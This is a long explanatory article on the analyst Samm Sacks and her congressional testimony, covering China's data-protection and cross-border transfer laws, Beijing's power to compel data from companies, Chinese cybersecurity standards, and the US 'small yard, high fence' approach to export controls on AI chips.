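# Samm Sacks at New America on Chinese data governance and US technology policy

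## Samm Sacks, New America and the laws under discussion

Samm Sacks is an American analyst of Chinese technology policy. She is a senior fellow at New America, a think tank in Washington, and at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center. Her main subject is data governance, the rules on who may collect data, where they must keep it, and to whom they may sell or send it. Between 2019 and 2023 she testified before Congress six times. Legislators wanted to know how to respond to the Chinese government's very large-scale data collection. Sacks told them that much of the remedy lay in American law, and she recommended a federal privacy law binding every company, American or foreign, along with strict controls on a small number of technologies.

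That answer depends on a reading of Chinese law and policy that few people in the room could check, because the documents are in Chinese.

### Career and present posts

Sacks studied Chinese before she worked on technology. According to the biography that the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) published for one of the hearings, she earned a degree in Chinese literature at Brown University and a master's in international relations at Yale, and was a Fulbright scholar in Beijing. The earliest jobs it lists are at two government contractors, Booz Allen Hamilton and Defense Group Inc., where she advised senior US officials on China's development in science and technology. According to her biography at DigiChina, a translation project she helps edit, she worked as an analyst and Chinese linguist with the intelligence community. This was probably during the same period.

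Sacks then moved into commercial work. She led analysis of China's technology sector at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and launched an industrial cybersecurity business in Asia for Siemens, the German engineering company, serving the energy sectors of Japan, South Korea and China. She later became a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. *Samm Sacks*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) profile from those years, describes her as running the "China Cyber Outlook", a project on Chinese data rules, technical standards and the expansion of Chinese technology companies abroad. By the time she joined New America, in early 2019 at the latest, Sacks had studied Chinese policy for officials who worried about what China might acquire and had worked for companies with business in China, and her testimony reflects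 the concerns of both.

Sacks had added the Yale post by June 2020, when it appeared in the notes to a podcast episode, Two Think Minimum's *Samm Sacks on the US-China Technology Relationship, Huawei, TikTok, and More* (2020). Both affiliations seem to be current. The American Academy in Berlin, where she was a lecturer in spring 2025, lists her at Yale and in New America's International Security Program. ITIF's *Samm Sacks*, her profile page at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, still listed the same two fellowships in July 2026, though the text may be older. Lawfare's *Samm Sacks*, on the legal and security website, also lists her as senior fellow for China at the Cross Border Data Forum, a non-profit group that works on international data transfers.

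Sacks is also writing a book for the University of Chicago Press. The 2020 podcast notes mention it, and the copy on Podbean gives the working title *Data and Great Power Competition*. By 2025 the American Academy was describing a book on data and trust in an era of rivalry with China. None of these profiles gives a publication date, and for now readers have to piece together her full argument from testimony and articles.

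Sacks (2021), in *Testimony of Samm Sacks*, told a Senate subcommittee that she also advises corporate clients on China's technology policies, and she told a House subcommittee the same in *Testimony of Samm Sacks* (2023). This work is relevant to how her testimony is read, but neither statement names the clients or their industries.

### New America and DigiChina

New America was founded in 1999. The World Economic Forum's *New America* describes it as a "think tank and civic enterprise". It publishes research and runs public forums and technology projects. China is a small part of its work. In March 2026 New America divided its work into five areas, including global security, and its upcoming events covered child care for student parents, drinking water data, the regional workforce and evictions in Washington.

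DigiChina began at New America in 2017. Its editor, Graham Webster, describes its origins in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. Specialists at several think tanks, consultancies and universities had started informally explaining Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to people who could not read them, and then took the idea to New America. Two years later, New America (2019) announced that Stanford University would become a partner. Stanford has published all new DigiChina work since March 2021, according to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021). By the time of Webster's interview, more than 40 people had contributed and the project had published over 80 translations and analyses. The Ford Foundation provides most of its funding. Sacks led its data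 governance work while it was at New America.

Webster justifies the project by arguing that people in Washington often call Chinese technology policy secret when much of it is public to anyone who reads Chinese. The Ethics + Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, an early funder, paid for translations that researchers and journalists could use for free.

In 2021 testimony, Sacks quoted Hong Yanqing, a leading Chinese scholar of data law, from an article that Yale's China Center had translated into English. Hong worried that a data agreement between the United States and the European Union would hurt Chinese companies. They would have to keep separate products for separate markets, as ByteDance does with TikTok abroad and Douyin at home, and could not use one global pool of data to improve their services. The translation lets American readers see that a prominent Chinese specialist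 considers isolation harmful, which they would be unlikely to guess from Beijing's preference for keeping data inside China.

A published text is evidence only of what a government has announced, and officials may enforce it loosely, selectively or not at all. Webster acknowledges that the Chinese system is often opaque.

### The congressional hearings

Sacks has testified at these six hearings:

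- 7 March 2019, Senate Commerce Subcommittee on Security: Chinese cybersecurity standards, data transfers and norms for emerging technology.
- 8 May 2019, House Foreign Affairs Committee: export controls, joint research on AI and American investment in science.
- 4 March 2020, Senate Judiciary Committee: large technology companies and Beijing.
- 7 December 2021, Senate Finance Subcommittee on Fiscal Responsibility and Economic Growth: data security and flows of data across borders.
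- 14 September 2022, Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law: protecting Americans' private information from hostile governments.
- 1 February 2023, House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce: technology competition with China.

The 2022 hearing took place, although the Senate Judiciary Committee's page for it, *Protecting Americans' Private Information from Hostile Foreign Powers* (2022), still marks it as postponed. The Strauss Center's *Klein Testifies Before Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2022) reported six days after the hearing on what another witness, Adam Klein, had told the senators, and Sacks later cited the hearing among her earlier testimonies.

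The February 2023 appearance appears to be her latest, though Congress has continued to hear about the subject from others. In April 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, held a hearing on Chinese data strategy, with the transcript published as *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026). Sacks was not among the seven witnesses. One of them, Joseph Lin, who runs a company called Twenty, argued that the United States treats the problem far too defensively. His proposal, continuous pressure on Chinese hackers and the infrastructure they use, is very different from a privacy law.

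### Why governments treat data as a resource and a risk

In April 2020 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a directive that named data as the fifth factor of production, after land, labor, capital and technology. Factors of production are the basic inputs an economy needs to make anything else. Adding data to the list implied that China should have a working market in it, and the outline of the five-year plan of March 2021 called for improving "the market of data factors". A separate plan for the big data industry, issued in November 2021, called for new mechanisms by 2025 for trading data and sending it across borders.

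The idea was older than the directive, and Sacks traces it through government-linked white papers on big data from 2014 onwards. The commercial reasoning is that companies with data on many kinds of customers can build AI products that suit those customers, and so win markets from companies that have less data.

Sacks rejects the popular comparison of data with oil. Oil is finite, and a barrel that one country burns is lost to the others, whereas many users can work from the same data at once. Volume is also a poor measure of data's value. Sacks uses the analyst Matt Sheehan's list of five things that matter for machine learning: quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access. If that is right, a government that hoards data, whether in Washington or Beijing, may weaken itself because its companies lose the variety that comes from abroad.

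The security risk comes mostly from combining records. At the 2026 hearing, Chris Slevin, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, noted that a single dataset may look harmless, but phone records, locations, payments and travel histories together can identify an intelligence officer and perhaps expose that officer to coercion. The US government presumes that Beijing already has the personnel records of roughly 21 million people that hackers stole from the federal Office of Personnel Management, which it could combine with other data. Sacks thinks the national security risk mainly concerns people with security clearances or access to critical infrastructure, while for everyone else the larger effect may be economic.

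American officials came to speak of data in similar terms. Matt Pottinger (2022), a former deputy national security adviser, testified to the Senate that Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had said that America's competitors see big data as a strategic asset and that Washington must do the same. Both governments had already acted on that view in the fight over TikTok. In 2020 the United States tried to force ByteDance to sell the app's American operations. According to a Library of Congress blog post (2025), the Chinese government halted the negotiations because it regards data as a national asset and the export of algorithms as a possible threat to its security.

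### The three Chinese laws

China's leaders have tried to serve both aims through three statutes.

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, covers networks and the equipment that runs them. It lets the state review products for security and requires some companies to store data in China, a practice called data localization. American industry disliked both provisions. At a March 2019 hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *China* (2023), Josh Kallmer of a technology trade association complained that products had to qualify as "secure and controllable". He said nobody had clearly defined the phrase and that the requirement in effect pushed customers to buy Chinese products. He also disputed that localization makes data safer, because companies find and patch weaknesses by exchanging information across borders in real time, and a rule that keeps the information at home slows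 them down.

Klein (2022) observed in *Protecting Americans' Private Information from Hostile Foreign Powers* that many countries besides China now require local data storage and give changing reasons for it, sometimes privacy and sometimes national security.

The Data Security Law took effect in 2021 and covers almost all data, personal or not. Officials are to sort government and industry data by category and grade, so that less sensitive data can circulate in the economy and the rest can stay under tighter control. One category is "important data", which Chinese authorities consider relevant to national security but have not fully defined.

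The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, is the closest of the three to a Western privacy law. It sets the conditions under which organizations may collect and use information about individuals, and gives those individuals some rights over it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation influenced Chinese data protection, a connection Sacks had researched at CSIS.

Observers disagree about the laws' purpose. Leland Miller, who co-chaired the 2026 hearing, called the first two "instruments of strategic data accumulation", with the state deciding which data is important and making companies hand it over. Sacks points to an early chapter of the Data Security Law on balancing security with development, and argues that outsiders who look only for security miss half of what drives Beijing. By her account, as of 2021, tension between these aims had helped keep the authorities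 from always enforcing the strictest reading of their own rules. The two views can be compatible, since a government would start by finding out what data exists whether it wanted to promote trade in data or seize it. Regulators' actions, rather than the statute's wording, show how much the development aim counts in practice.

### CFIUS and data brokers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks, which can include personal data. Klein (2025) told the Senate that when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt and put itself up for sale, a notice in the court case strongly implied that CFIUS could review any sale to a Chinese buyer. The company said it would not accept any bids from China.

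A data broker collects and sells personal data about people who are not its customers. Buying a broker's files does not give the buyer a stake in an American business, so CFIUS ordinarily has no investment to review. When Sacks began testifying, a foreign buyer could often get such files legally. The Justice Department's bulk data rule, which grew out of a February 2024 executive order, now restricts sales of sensitive American data to China and several other countries.

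## How China controls data, by law and in practice

Chinese regulators decide whether companies may send data they collect in China out of the country, under rules the regulators issued in 2022 and loosened in 2024. Police and security agencies can also demand the data, under much vaguer provisions. Sacks has written about both powers, and in each case she argues that how officials apply the law matters as much as its text.

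### The rules on data leaving China

The transfer rules go back to Article 37 of the 2017 Cybersecurity Law, which covers operators of "critical information infrastructure", roughly the networks the state considers essential. These operators must store personal information and important data in China. They may send it abroad only when this is "truly necessary" and after a government security assessment. The law left the details to regulations that took five years to appear. In the meantime, the Personal Information Protection Law extended controls on data exports to many more companies.

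The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and outbound data transfers, issued the missing measures in July 2022. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), companies had to apply for an assessment if they exported important data, personal data on more than 100,000 people, or sensitive personal data on more than 10,000. A company that handled data on more than a million people had to apply before exporting any personal data.

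Applicants assessed their own risks and then sent the file to the provincial office, which had five working days to check that it was complete. The national CAC then had up to seven working days to accept it and 45 to decide, and could extend the 45. Without an extension, the process could take more than eleven weeks, and approval lasted two years. Reviewers also considered the receiving country's data protection laws, which applicants could not change.

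Companies complained, and the CAC's own staff may have been struggling with the workload. In September 2023 the agency published a much looser draft, and in March 2024 it put the final provisions into force. Sacks, Zeng and Webster (2024), in *Moving Data, Moving Target*, describe the new tiers for non-sensitive personal data:

- Under 100,000 people: no filing of any kind.
- From 100,000 to under 1 million: a standard contract with the foreign recipient, on terms the regulator sets, or certification by an approved body.
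- 1 million or more: a security assessment.

(A table in the paper puts the top of the middle tier at 9,999,999. That is a misprint, and both the paper's text and the regulation give one million.)

The text in Deloitte's *Regulations on Promoting and Regulating the Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) shows that the relaxation was selective. The assessment threshold for sensitive data stayed at 10,000 people, and smaller exports still need a contract or certification. Operators of critical infrastructure did not get the new tiers. But the provisions dropped the special rule for companies holding data on a million people and exempted several routine transfers, such as those needed to book a flight, make a payment abroad or manage staff across borders. Exempt transfers do not count towards the thresholds, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *China Eases Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows*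 (2024), so an employer can leave its own workforce out of the total.

The counting period also changed, which can determine whether a company needs a security assessment. Take a company that holds data on fewer than a million people and steadily exports ordinary personal data on 60,000 new customers a year. Under the 2022 measures, the count ran from 1 January of the previous year, so the company would have passed 100,000 around the end of August in its second year and needed an assessment. Under the 2024 provisions, the count returns to zero every 1 January, so it never goes above 60,000 and the company has nothing to file.

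In general, a company that exports data on about the same number of people each year used to need an assessment if that number was above 50,000, and now needs one at a million. The rule is twenty times looser for such a company, although the threshold itself rose only tenfold.

### What counts as important data

Sacks and her co-authors, Krystal Chen Zeng of the Yale center and Graham Webster of DigiChina, thought the effect of this relaxation would depend on four uncertainties. The most serious concerned "important data", because none of the exemptions for personal data apply once officials classify that data as important.

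The 2022 measures define important data as data that could harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health if someone altered, leaked or misused it. That could cover much of what an ordinary business holds. Article 2 of the 2024 provisions was supposed to help, but it sends a mixed message. It requires companies to identify and declare their important data, yet says they need not apply for an assessment of any data that the authorities have not told them, or announced publicly, is important. On a strict reading, a company must search its own files and is at fault if it misses something, while a lenient reading lets it wait to hear from officials. Xinhua's *China issues regulations on cross-border data flows* (2024), the state news agency's summary, included both statements without reconciling them. Sacks and colleagues suspected that the mixed message was deliberate,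 since new regulations that September repeated it.

The CAC has since been mostly lenient. China Briefing's *Cross-Border Data Transfers Official Q&A (II)* (2025) summarizes the CAC's May 2025 guidance, under which a company commits no violation by failing to report important data if its sector has no published standard and nobody has notified it. Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2025) calls this a safe harbor. A company that receives a notice has two months to apply for an assessment if it wants to keep exporting the data.

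The safe harbor has limits. Manufacturing, telecommunications and several other fields already have standards, so companies in them must search their files. Other agencies may pass on their rules in meetings or internal documents instead of publishing them. Nigel Cory, a trade consultant who testified at the April 2026 hearing on Chinese data strategy, also objects that regulators can classify commercial data as important after the fact. His *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026) quotes the 2024 paper's remark that no guidance had clarified Article 2, but that remark was out of date by then. His objection still holds, and the two-month deadline in effect allows for late classification.

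Important data can leave China with the CAC's approval, and the agency has published figures on how often it grants it. The CAC had completed 298 assessments by March 2025, according to SESEC's *Part 2—Q&A on China's Data Export Security Management Policies*, a translation by a European standards project. Of these, 44 involved important data, and seven of the 44 (15.9%) failed. The 44 applications covered 509 data items, of which the CAC approved only 325 for export. More than a third of the items therefore stayed in China, and some companies that passed must have received approval for less than they requested. The figures also exclude companies that decided not to apply.

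China's 2021 trial rules on car data, which listed types of important data for the industry, show how a broad definition works in practice. In May 2021, while the rules were still in draft, Tesla announced that it had set up a data center in China to store data from the cars it sold there. The Chinese lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) explain in *行稳致远* that some of the categories depended only on the kind of data, with no numerical threshold and no link to the company's purpose in using it. Companies with sound business reasons therefore struggled to export data that had little to do with national security.

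The Beijing Municipal Government's list, *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*, gives an idea of how broad the categories are. It covers images of the surroundings of military sites and government offices, traffic flows that reflect the state of the economy, and data on how charging networks operate. It also covers video from outside the car that includes faces or license plates, which almost any camera on a city street will record. In January 2026, more than four years after the trial rules, eight government departments issued guidelines that define the categories more closely and exempt some transfers.

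### Large companies, free trade zones and "necessity"

The new thresholds did little for big companies, since a million people is less than a tenth of one percent of China's roughly 1.09 billion internet users. Sacks and her co-authors thought companies above that line would have to choose between an uncertain assessment, an expensive redesign of their systems, and pulling some business out of China. Later guidance clarified the procedure but did not ease it. According to MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026), a company that starts the year on standard contracts and then passes a million people must file for an assessment, which will also cover the data it has already sent under those contracts.

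Free trade zones, which have lighter economic rules, have changed the most. The 2024 provisions let each zone write its own "negative list" of data that needs an assessment, contract or certification before it can leave China. All other data can leave without these steps. A positive list exempts only the data it names. Tianjin published the first negative list in May 2024, and Shanghai, Beijing and Pingtan in Fujian province followed with negative or positive lists by the end of August. Sacks and colleagues could not tell who would qualify. A company might be able to register an office in a zone, but moving a data center there would be harder.

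Two cities have largely removed that problem for local companies. Shanghai introduced a negative list for its free trade zone in February 2025 and extended it citywide in April 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai expands application of negative list for outbound data transfers* (2026). Any company registered in Shanghai that exports data from there can now use the list, according to China Briefing. Beijing followed in May, adding sectors that include medical devices and autonomous driving, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (2026). Neither change helps companies registered elsewhere and outside any free trade zone.

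Reed Smith's *Data policies for free trade zones* gives an example of how a free trade zone's list can ease the national rules. A medical device maker in central Beijing sends abroad the data of 30,000 people in clinical trials. Because health data is sensitive and the number of people is over the limit of 10,000, the national rules would require a security assessment. Under Beijing's list, the company can instead file a standard contract with the local regulator.

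The last uncertainty concerned the word "necessary", which appears in Article 37 and again in the 2024 exemptions. If officials interpret it narrowly, a multinational may have to cut its Chinese operations off from its global systems. The CAC explained in April 2025 that it considers whether the transfer itself, the number of people covered and each data field are necessary. It takes the company's declared business purpose into account but makes the judgment itself. It has promised more detailed guidance for particular industries and continues to publish notes. Mok (2026), in *Questions and Answers on Policies and Regulations*, lists one from July 2026 on sending staff data abroad.

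In practice, the necessity requirement seems to block few transfers. Chik reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the CAC said it had approved more than 90% of data exports in 2024. It refused most of the others because companies had not obtained people's consent, and only a few because the export was not necessary enough or posed a security risk. This is the regulator's own account, and it again covers only the transfers that companies submitted.

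### Security against growth

The Chinese government cares a great deal about controlling data, yet it loosened its rules less than two years after issuing them. Chinese scholars close to the process described the change as a correction. Hong Yanqing, a data law scholar, wrote that Beijing was trying to "rebalance" economic and security aims. Wang Xixin of Peking University saw the change as a message to foreigners who thought China cared only about keeping data at home. Sacks and her co-authors concluded that officials believed "the data gates had closed too far".

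Cory says the changes have not yet proved commercially significant, especially compared with most other countries' rules. That is a reasonable view for very large companies, but it is harder to accept for a company with 60,000 new customers a year, which used to face a review of eleven weeks or more and now has no paperwork to file.

Separate agencies also pursue the two aims. The CAC handles security, and the National Data Bureau, set up in 2023, is supposed to get data circulating in the economy. Cory expects the CAC to win whenever they conflict, partly because it is an organ of the Communist Party as well as of the state. He points to the slow start of the official exchanges where companies are meant to trade data. Before a restructuring, the first exchange, in Guiyang, did less than 5 million yuan of business a year. By mid-2023 three exchanges had each passed 1 billion yuan, still a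 tiny amount compared with the data industry, which the government puts at 5.86 trillion yuan in 2024. Cory blames the security rules. Unclear ownership of data probably matters too, as he acknowledges, and looser export rules would not fix that.

Sometimes one document states both aims. The Beijing Municipal Government's rules for managing its negative list for data exports, *数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*, start with the principle of holding the security bottom line, then add the principle of helping industry develop. The city's commerce bureau manages the list together with the police and the state security bureau.

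Enforcement has become stricter even as the rules have loosened. In September 2025 the authorities penalized Dior for sending personal information to its French parent without approval. In January 2026 Shanghai's regulator publicized a case against a hotel company that, according to Conventus Law, had applied for a security assessment but still exported customer data illegally. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since the start of 2026, raised the maximum fine for severe violations to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

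The record since 2024 supports Sacks's view that Beijing gives real weight to development, at least for routine commercial data about people, though it still puts security first for important data.

### What the state can demand from companies

None of these rules limits what Chinese authorities can demand. Sacks addressed that power at the Senate Judiciary Committee's March 2020 hearing, *Dangerous Partners*. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired it, had called Apple and TikTok two sides of the same coin on data security. Sacks disagreed, because Apple's Chinese business mostly holds data on Chinese citizens, and the worry is that Apple might help the state suppress dissent. TikTok holds data on Americans, which raises a question of US national security.

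A month later, Sacks (2020) set out the argument for a wider audience in *Data Security and U.S.-China Tech Entanglement*. She accepts that Beijing can compel a company to hand over data. Article 28 of the Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security. The law does not specify whether that includes encryption keys or monitoring by the security services, and Sacks leaves the question open.

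She disputes that the state therefore has live access to everything. By her account, an agency makes a request, and someone at the company reviews it and replies. Compliance is often a long negotiation with local officials, who are under heavy pressure to deliver economic growth and have little reason to drive a large employer away. Companies sometimes get friendly officials in one agency to hold off the security bureau. The government also has no single store of all the data it collects. The central bank and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, have a history of withholding data from each other.

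One of Sacks's two examples is the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which ranks computer systems from 1 to 5 by their importance to national security. The 2007 version covered only systems under government control, but a revision under way in 2020 extended it to every network operator, including private and foreign companies. A company grades itself and then brings in an outside auditor, usually one with links to the local police, who reports to the public security bureau. Systems at level 3 and above must undergo "cybersecurity monitoring" connected to the police. Nobody had defined this term, and Sacks wondered whether it meant a device on the network or a sleepy guard in the building. The written scheme did not require companies to provide all their data or their encryption keys, and by her account they negotiated with regulators to avoid the strictest interpretation.

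The second is the Cryptography Law, which took effect in January 2020. The government wants every company to use Chinese encryption, but most foreign companies did not, and regulators rarely made them. For two decades, an exception had covered products in which encryption was only one feature among others, such as ordinary business software. The new law removed that exception, and Sacks said nobody knew what would happen next. Her evidence of lenient enforcement therefore covers only the years up to 2020, under the old rules.

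### How far the argument holds

Much of the evidence that Chinese companies resist government requests for data comes from private conversations. Sacks reports that many companies say they routinely push back but will not discuss it publicly, because publicity makes officials press harder. This is plausible, but their silence also means that outsiders cannot check the claim, and the companies have an obvious interest in foreigners believing it.

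Sacks cites a few public cases of Chinese companies refusing government requests for data. Didi, the ride-hailing company, at first refused to give data to police investigating the murder of passengers. Alibaba and Tencent refused to feed their transaction data into a credit reporting program under the central bank. These refusals are good evidence that Chinese companies are not simply arms of the state. But the requests came from ordinary police and from a financial regulator that wanted commercially valuable records. Washington worries about intelligence services seeking data on foreigners, and a company's refusal of such a request would probably never become public.

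Critics reply that the legal power matters more than how often anyone uses it. Cory describes the compulsion as "always on". The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The US Department of Homeland Security warned in December 2020 that this and similar laws require secret cooperation from Chinese companies that run data centers, even abroad. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, reads the 2017 law's provision more cautiously and doubts that its drafters meant to make everyone take an active part in gathering information. Cory grants that Daum may be right but thinks it makes little practical difference. China has no independent court that could stop an agency from taking a company's data, and no rule that would make the taking public. Unlike large American cloud companies, none of the big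 Chinese platforms in Southeast Asia publishes reports on government requests.

Cory, too, concedes that public evidence cannot settle whether Beijing deliberately uses Chinese companies abroad to collect foreign data or whether the data simply accumulates as the companies expand.

He and Sacks largely agree about the law. She wrote in 2020 that "If the Chinese government wants something, they can get it", and that Chinese companies cannot guarantee that the government won't get access, because the system lacks clear law, oversight and ways to contest a demand. They disagree about how much the friction protects people, which probably depends on what the state wants. Manual requests, rival agencies and protective local officials make it hard to collect everything on everyone, but they are much less of an obstacle to obtaining one person's location history, because a determined agency has to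 win only one negotiation. So the friction gives the least protection to people with clearances or access to critical infrastructure, where Sacks sees the main security risk.

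## Competing with China over technology

Foreign companies may have to reveal sensitive information simply to sell their products in China, long before any police request. Sacks raised this problem in her first testimony, to a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2019. In May she told the House Foreign Affairs Committee how the United States should protect its technology from China. Both times she gave much the same advice, which was to choose a few things that matter and press hard on those.

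### Chinese cybersecurity standards

China issued more than 300 cybersecurity standards between 2015 and early 2019. Sacks and a colleague, Manyi Kathy Li, translated and analyzed them at CSIS. Most are officially "recommended" rather than mandatory. Beijing has to disclose its mandatory standards to the World Trade Organization, and in 2017 it downgraded more than 1,000 of them to recommendations.

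In practice, a company often cannot sell without meeting the standards. Government bodies and state-owned companies write them into their purchasing requirements, and some private customers refuse to buy products without the right certificate. Sacks told the senators that deals had fallen through for this reason.

The most direct harm comes from product reviews. Suppliers of processors, operating systems and office software have to submit design documents and source code, which companies usually keep secret. The standards also favor local firms through vague criteria, such as the "secure and controllable" requirement that Josh Kallmer criticized at the same hearing. Chinese companies may also worry less about showing their code to their own government. Some standards conflict with international ones, so foreign firms have to build a separate version for China that may not work with their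 products elsewhere.

American and Chinese officials were negotiating a trade deal at the time, and Sacks wanted the American side to concentrate on three demands:

- **Standards:** Beijing should revise rules that pressure companies to disclose source code, encryption keys or product specifications, and let accredited international bodies take part in reviews.
- **Data:** It should let more commercial data leave the country without opaque security audits, and join the Asia-Pacific system of cross-border privacy rules. In return, Washington would keep its own security reviews of access to Americans' data narrow.
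- **Theft of intellectual property:** It should jail offenders as well as fine them, and protect the business secrets that companies submit to government reviewers.

Sacks thought Beijing might accept these demands because none of them required it to dismantle state capitalism or give up its technological ambitions. The subcommittee's chairman complained of "promise fatigue". He had been in the Oval Office in 2003 when a Chinese vice premier promised to tackle intellectual property theft, and he said the theft had since got worse. Sacks also thought promises were not enough, because China had broken a 2015 agreement on commercial hacking. She wanted a system to monitor compliance.

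Sacks also recommended acting with allies. In 2009, joint pressure from the United States, Japan and Europe led Beijing to suspend a rule that computers sold in China must carry screening software called Green Dam. Hundreds of standards, however, would be much harder to police than that single requirement. By May, she was warning that the standards problem would probably outlast any trade deal, even one that prohibited forced technology transfer.

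### A small yard and a high fence

For American technology, Sacks recommended a "small yard, high fence", an approach she and Lorand Laskai had set out in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018. The phrase came from Robert Gates, who as defense secretary in 2010 wanted to reform export controls, the rules on which goods companies need a license to sell abroad. The White House thought the system tried to protect too much. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) quoted the White House's aim as "to build high walls around a smaller yard". Gates cited Frederick the Great's maxim that he who defends everything defends nothing, according to Arms Control Today's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul*.

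Sacks applied the idea to China because, she argued, the two countries' technology industries depend on each other. Leading chipmakers earn large profits in China and spend much of the money on research. Chinese start-ups were doing strong work in computer vision, speech recognition and machine translation, and American companies needed access to it. A blanket ban would therefore deprive the United States of money and knowledge. She also warned against treating every Chinese student or scientist as a spy.

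Another witness in May, the Princeton professor Aaron Friedberg, took a harder line. In the hearing record, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Smart Competition* (2019), he attributed the trouble to the nature of Communist Party rule and said a period of intensifying rivalry was inevitable unless the United States gave way. He wanted Washington to stop making it easier for Beijing to sustain its economic model. He too wanted to avoid "imposing undue costs on ourselves", but he expected much less from cooperation.

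### Three tests for export controls

The Commerce Department had proposed a list of "emerging technologies" to control. Sacks declined to offer a list of her own, because nobody could know in advance which technologies would prove crucial. She proposed three tests instead, and a technology should meet all of them:

1. It is essential to military technology. It is not enough that armed forces use it or could use it, since they buy many ordinary commercial products.
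2. Few people understand it, and those experts are in the United States or like-minded countries.
3. The United States is truly ahead, and only it and countries with similar export controls develop the technology.

The third test protects American suppliers. If manufacturers can get an equivalent part from a country without controls, they will redesign their products to avoid the American one. Sacks wanted military and civilian reviewers, including people from industry, to keep reassessing the list.

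Advanced AI chips illustrate how the tests might work, although Sacks did not apply the tests to these chips in her testimony.

The third test is the easiest to meet. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told the Senate that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times more powerful than those of Huawei, China's leading supplier. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The test is harder to meet for the machines that make chips, because Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China many of them.

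The second test has a mixed result. Huawei designs AI chips, so knowledge of how to design them has already spread, but very few companies know how to make the best chips in large numbers.

People would disagree about the first test. The chips are commercial products used mostly for civilian work. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who has often written with Sacks, argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that no military is known to have gained a decisive capability from generative AI. Feith points to AI's growing power in cyberattacks and to the use of precise intelligence in recent wars. On a strict reading of "essential", the chips would probably have failed the test in 2019. By 2026 the case that they met it was much stronger, but it still depended partly on a forecast.

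### Joint research on AI

Because export controls work badly on basic research, Sacks suggested that the United States work through international standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, on a common way to assess joint AI projects with Chinese partners. The assessment would cover whether the Chinese government might co-opt the work, how close it was to practical use, and how far the technology had already spread. Outside auditors might check the results.

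She admitted that this would be difficult. The same facial recognition software can identify customers in a shop or targets for a drone. Researchers publish much of their best code openly, and after that nobody can control who uses it. Cutting ties would also let Americans see less of what Chinese laboratories were doing.

The abuses in Xinjiang made the question urgent. Chinese authorities there were using facial recognition, biometric scans and phone searches to help monitor and detain Uyghurs and other Muslims. Estimates of the number affected ran to more than a million. Computer vision research that seemed harmless could contribute to these abuses. Sacks thought a standard would at least make researchers consider the danger before they began.

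She did not address a weakness in the proposal. In March she had described Beijing's efforts to influence AI standards, including by hosting a major international meeting. Chinese representatives would presumably have a say in any new standard and would be unlikely to accept one that treated their government's conduct in Xinjiang as a reason to refuse a project. A code written by American universities and companies would avoid that problem but bind fewer people.

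### What happened to the small yard

The Biden administration adopted the phrase. In April 2023, Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, described its controls as "tailored measures" on a narrow slice of technology and denied that they were a blockade. By then the controls were already growing:

- **October 2022:** The Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them.
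- **October 2023:** It added more kinds of equipment and extended the equipment rules to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.
- **December 2024:** It added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains.
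- **January 2025:** It issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered the weights of some AI models, the numbers a model learns in training.

Mastanduno (2025) calls this a dramatic expansion. One reason is that the administration used a looser test than Sacks's. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, listed four questions that guided its decisions. The questions about substitutes and building a coalition of allies resemble her third test. But the first was whether a technology is, or probably will become, "foundational to U.S. national security". That covers far more than technology essential to weapons and allows controls based on a prediction.

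Triolo argues that the set of restricted technologies grew to include whole supply chains. The 2022 rules treated the 16/14-nanometer generation of chip manufacturing as advanced, when the leading companies had already moved on to 7 and 5 nanometers. He also cites a New York Fed study that found significant costs for the American firms whose technology the controls were meant to protect. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring licenses to export seven rare earth elements and magnets, which American missile guidance systems need.

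Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, a reply to Triolo, argues instead that the controls are too weak. China had pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, well before the controls, and its most advanced manufacturing remains expensive and wasteful. Both sides are partly right. The controls have cost American companies sales, as Sacks predicted, but so far the United States has kept a very large lead in AI chips.

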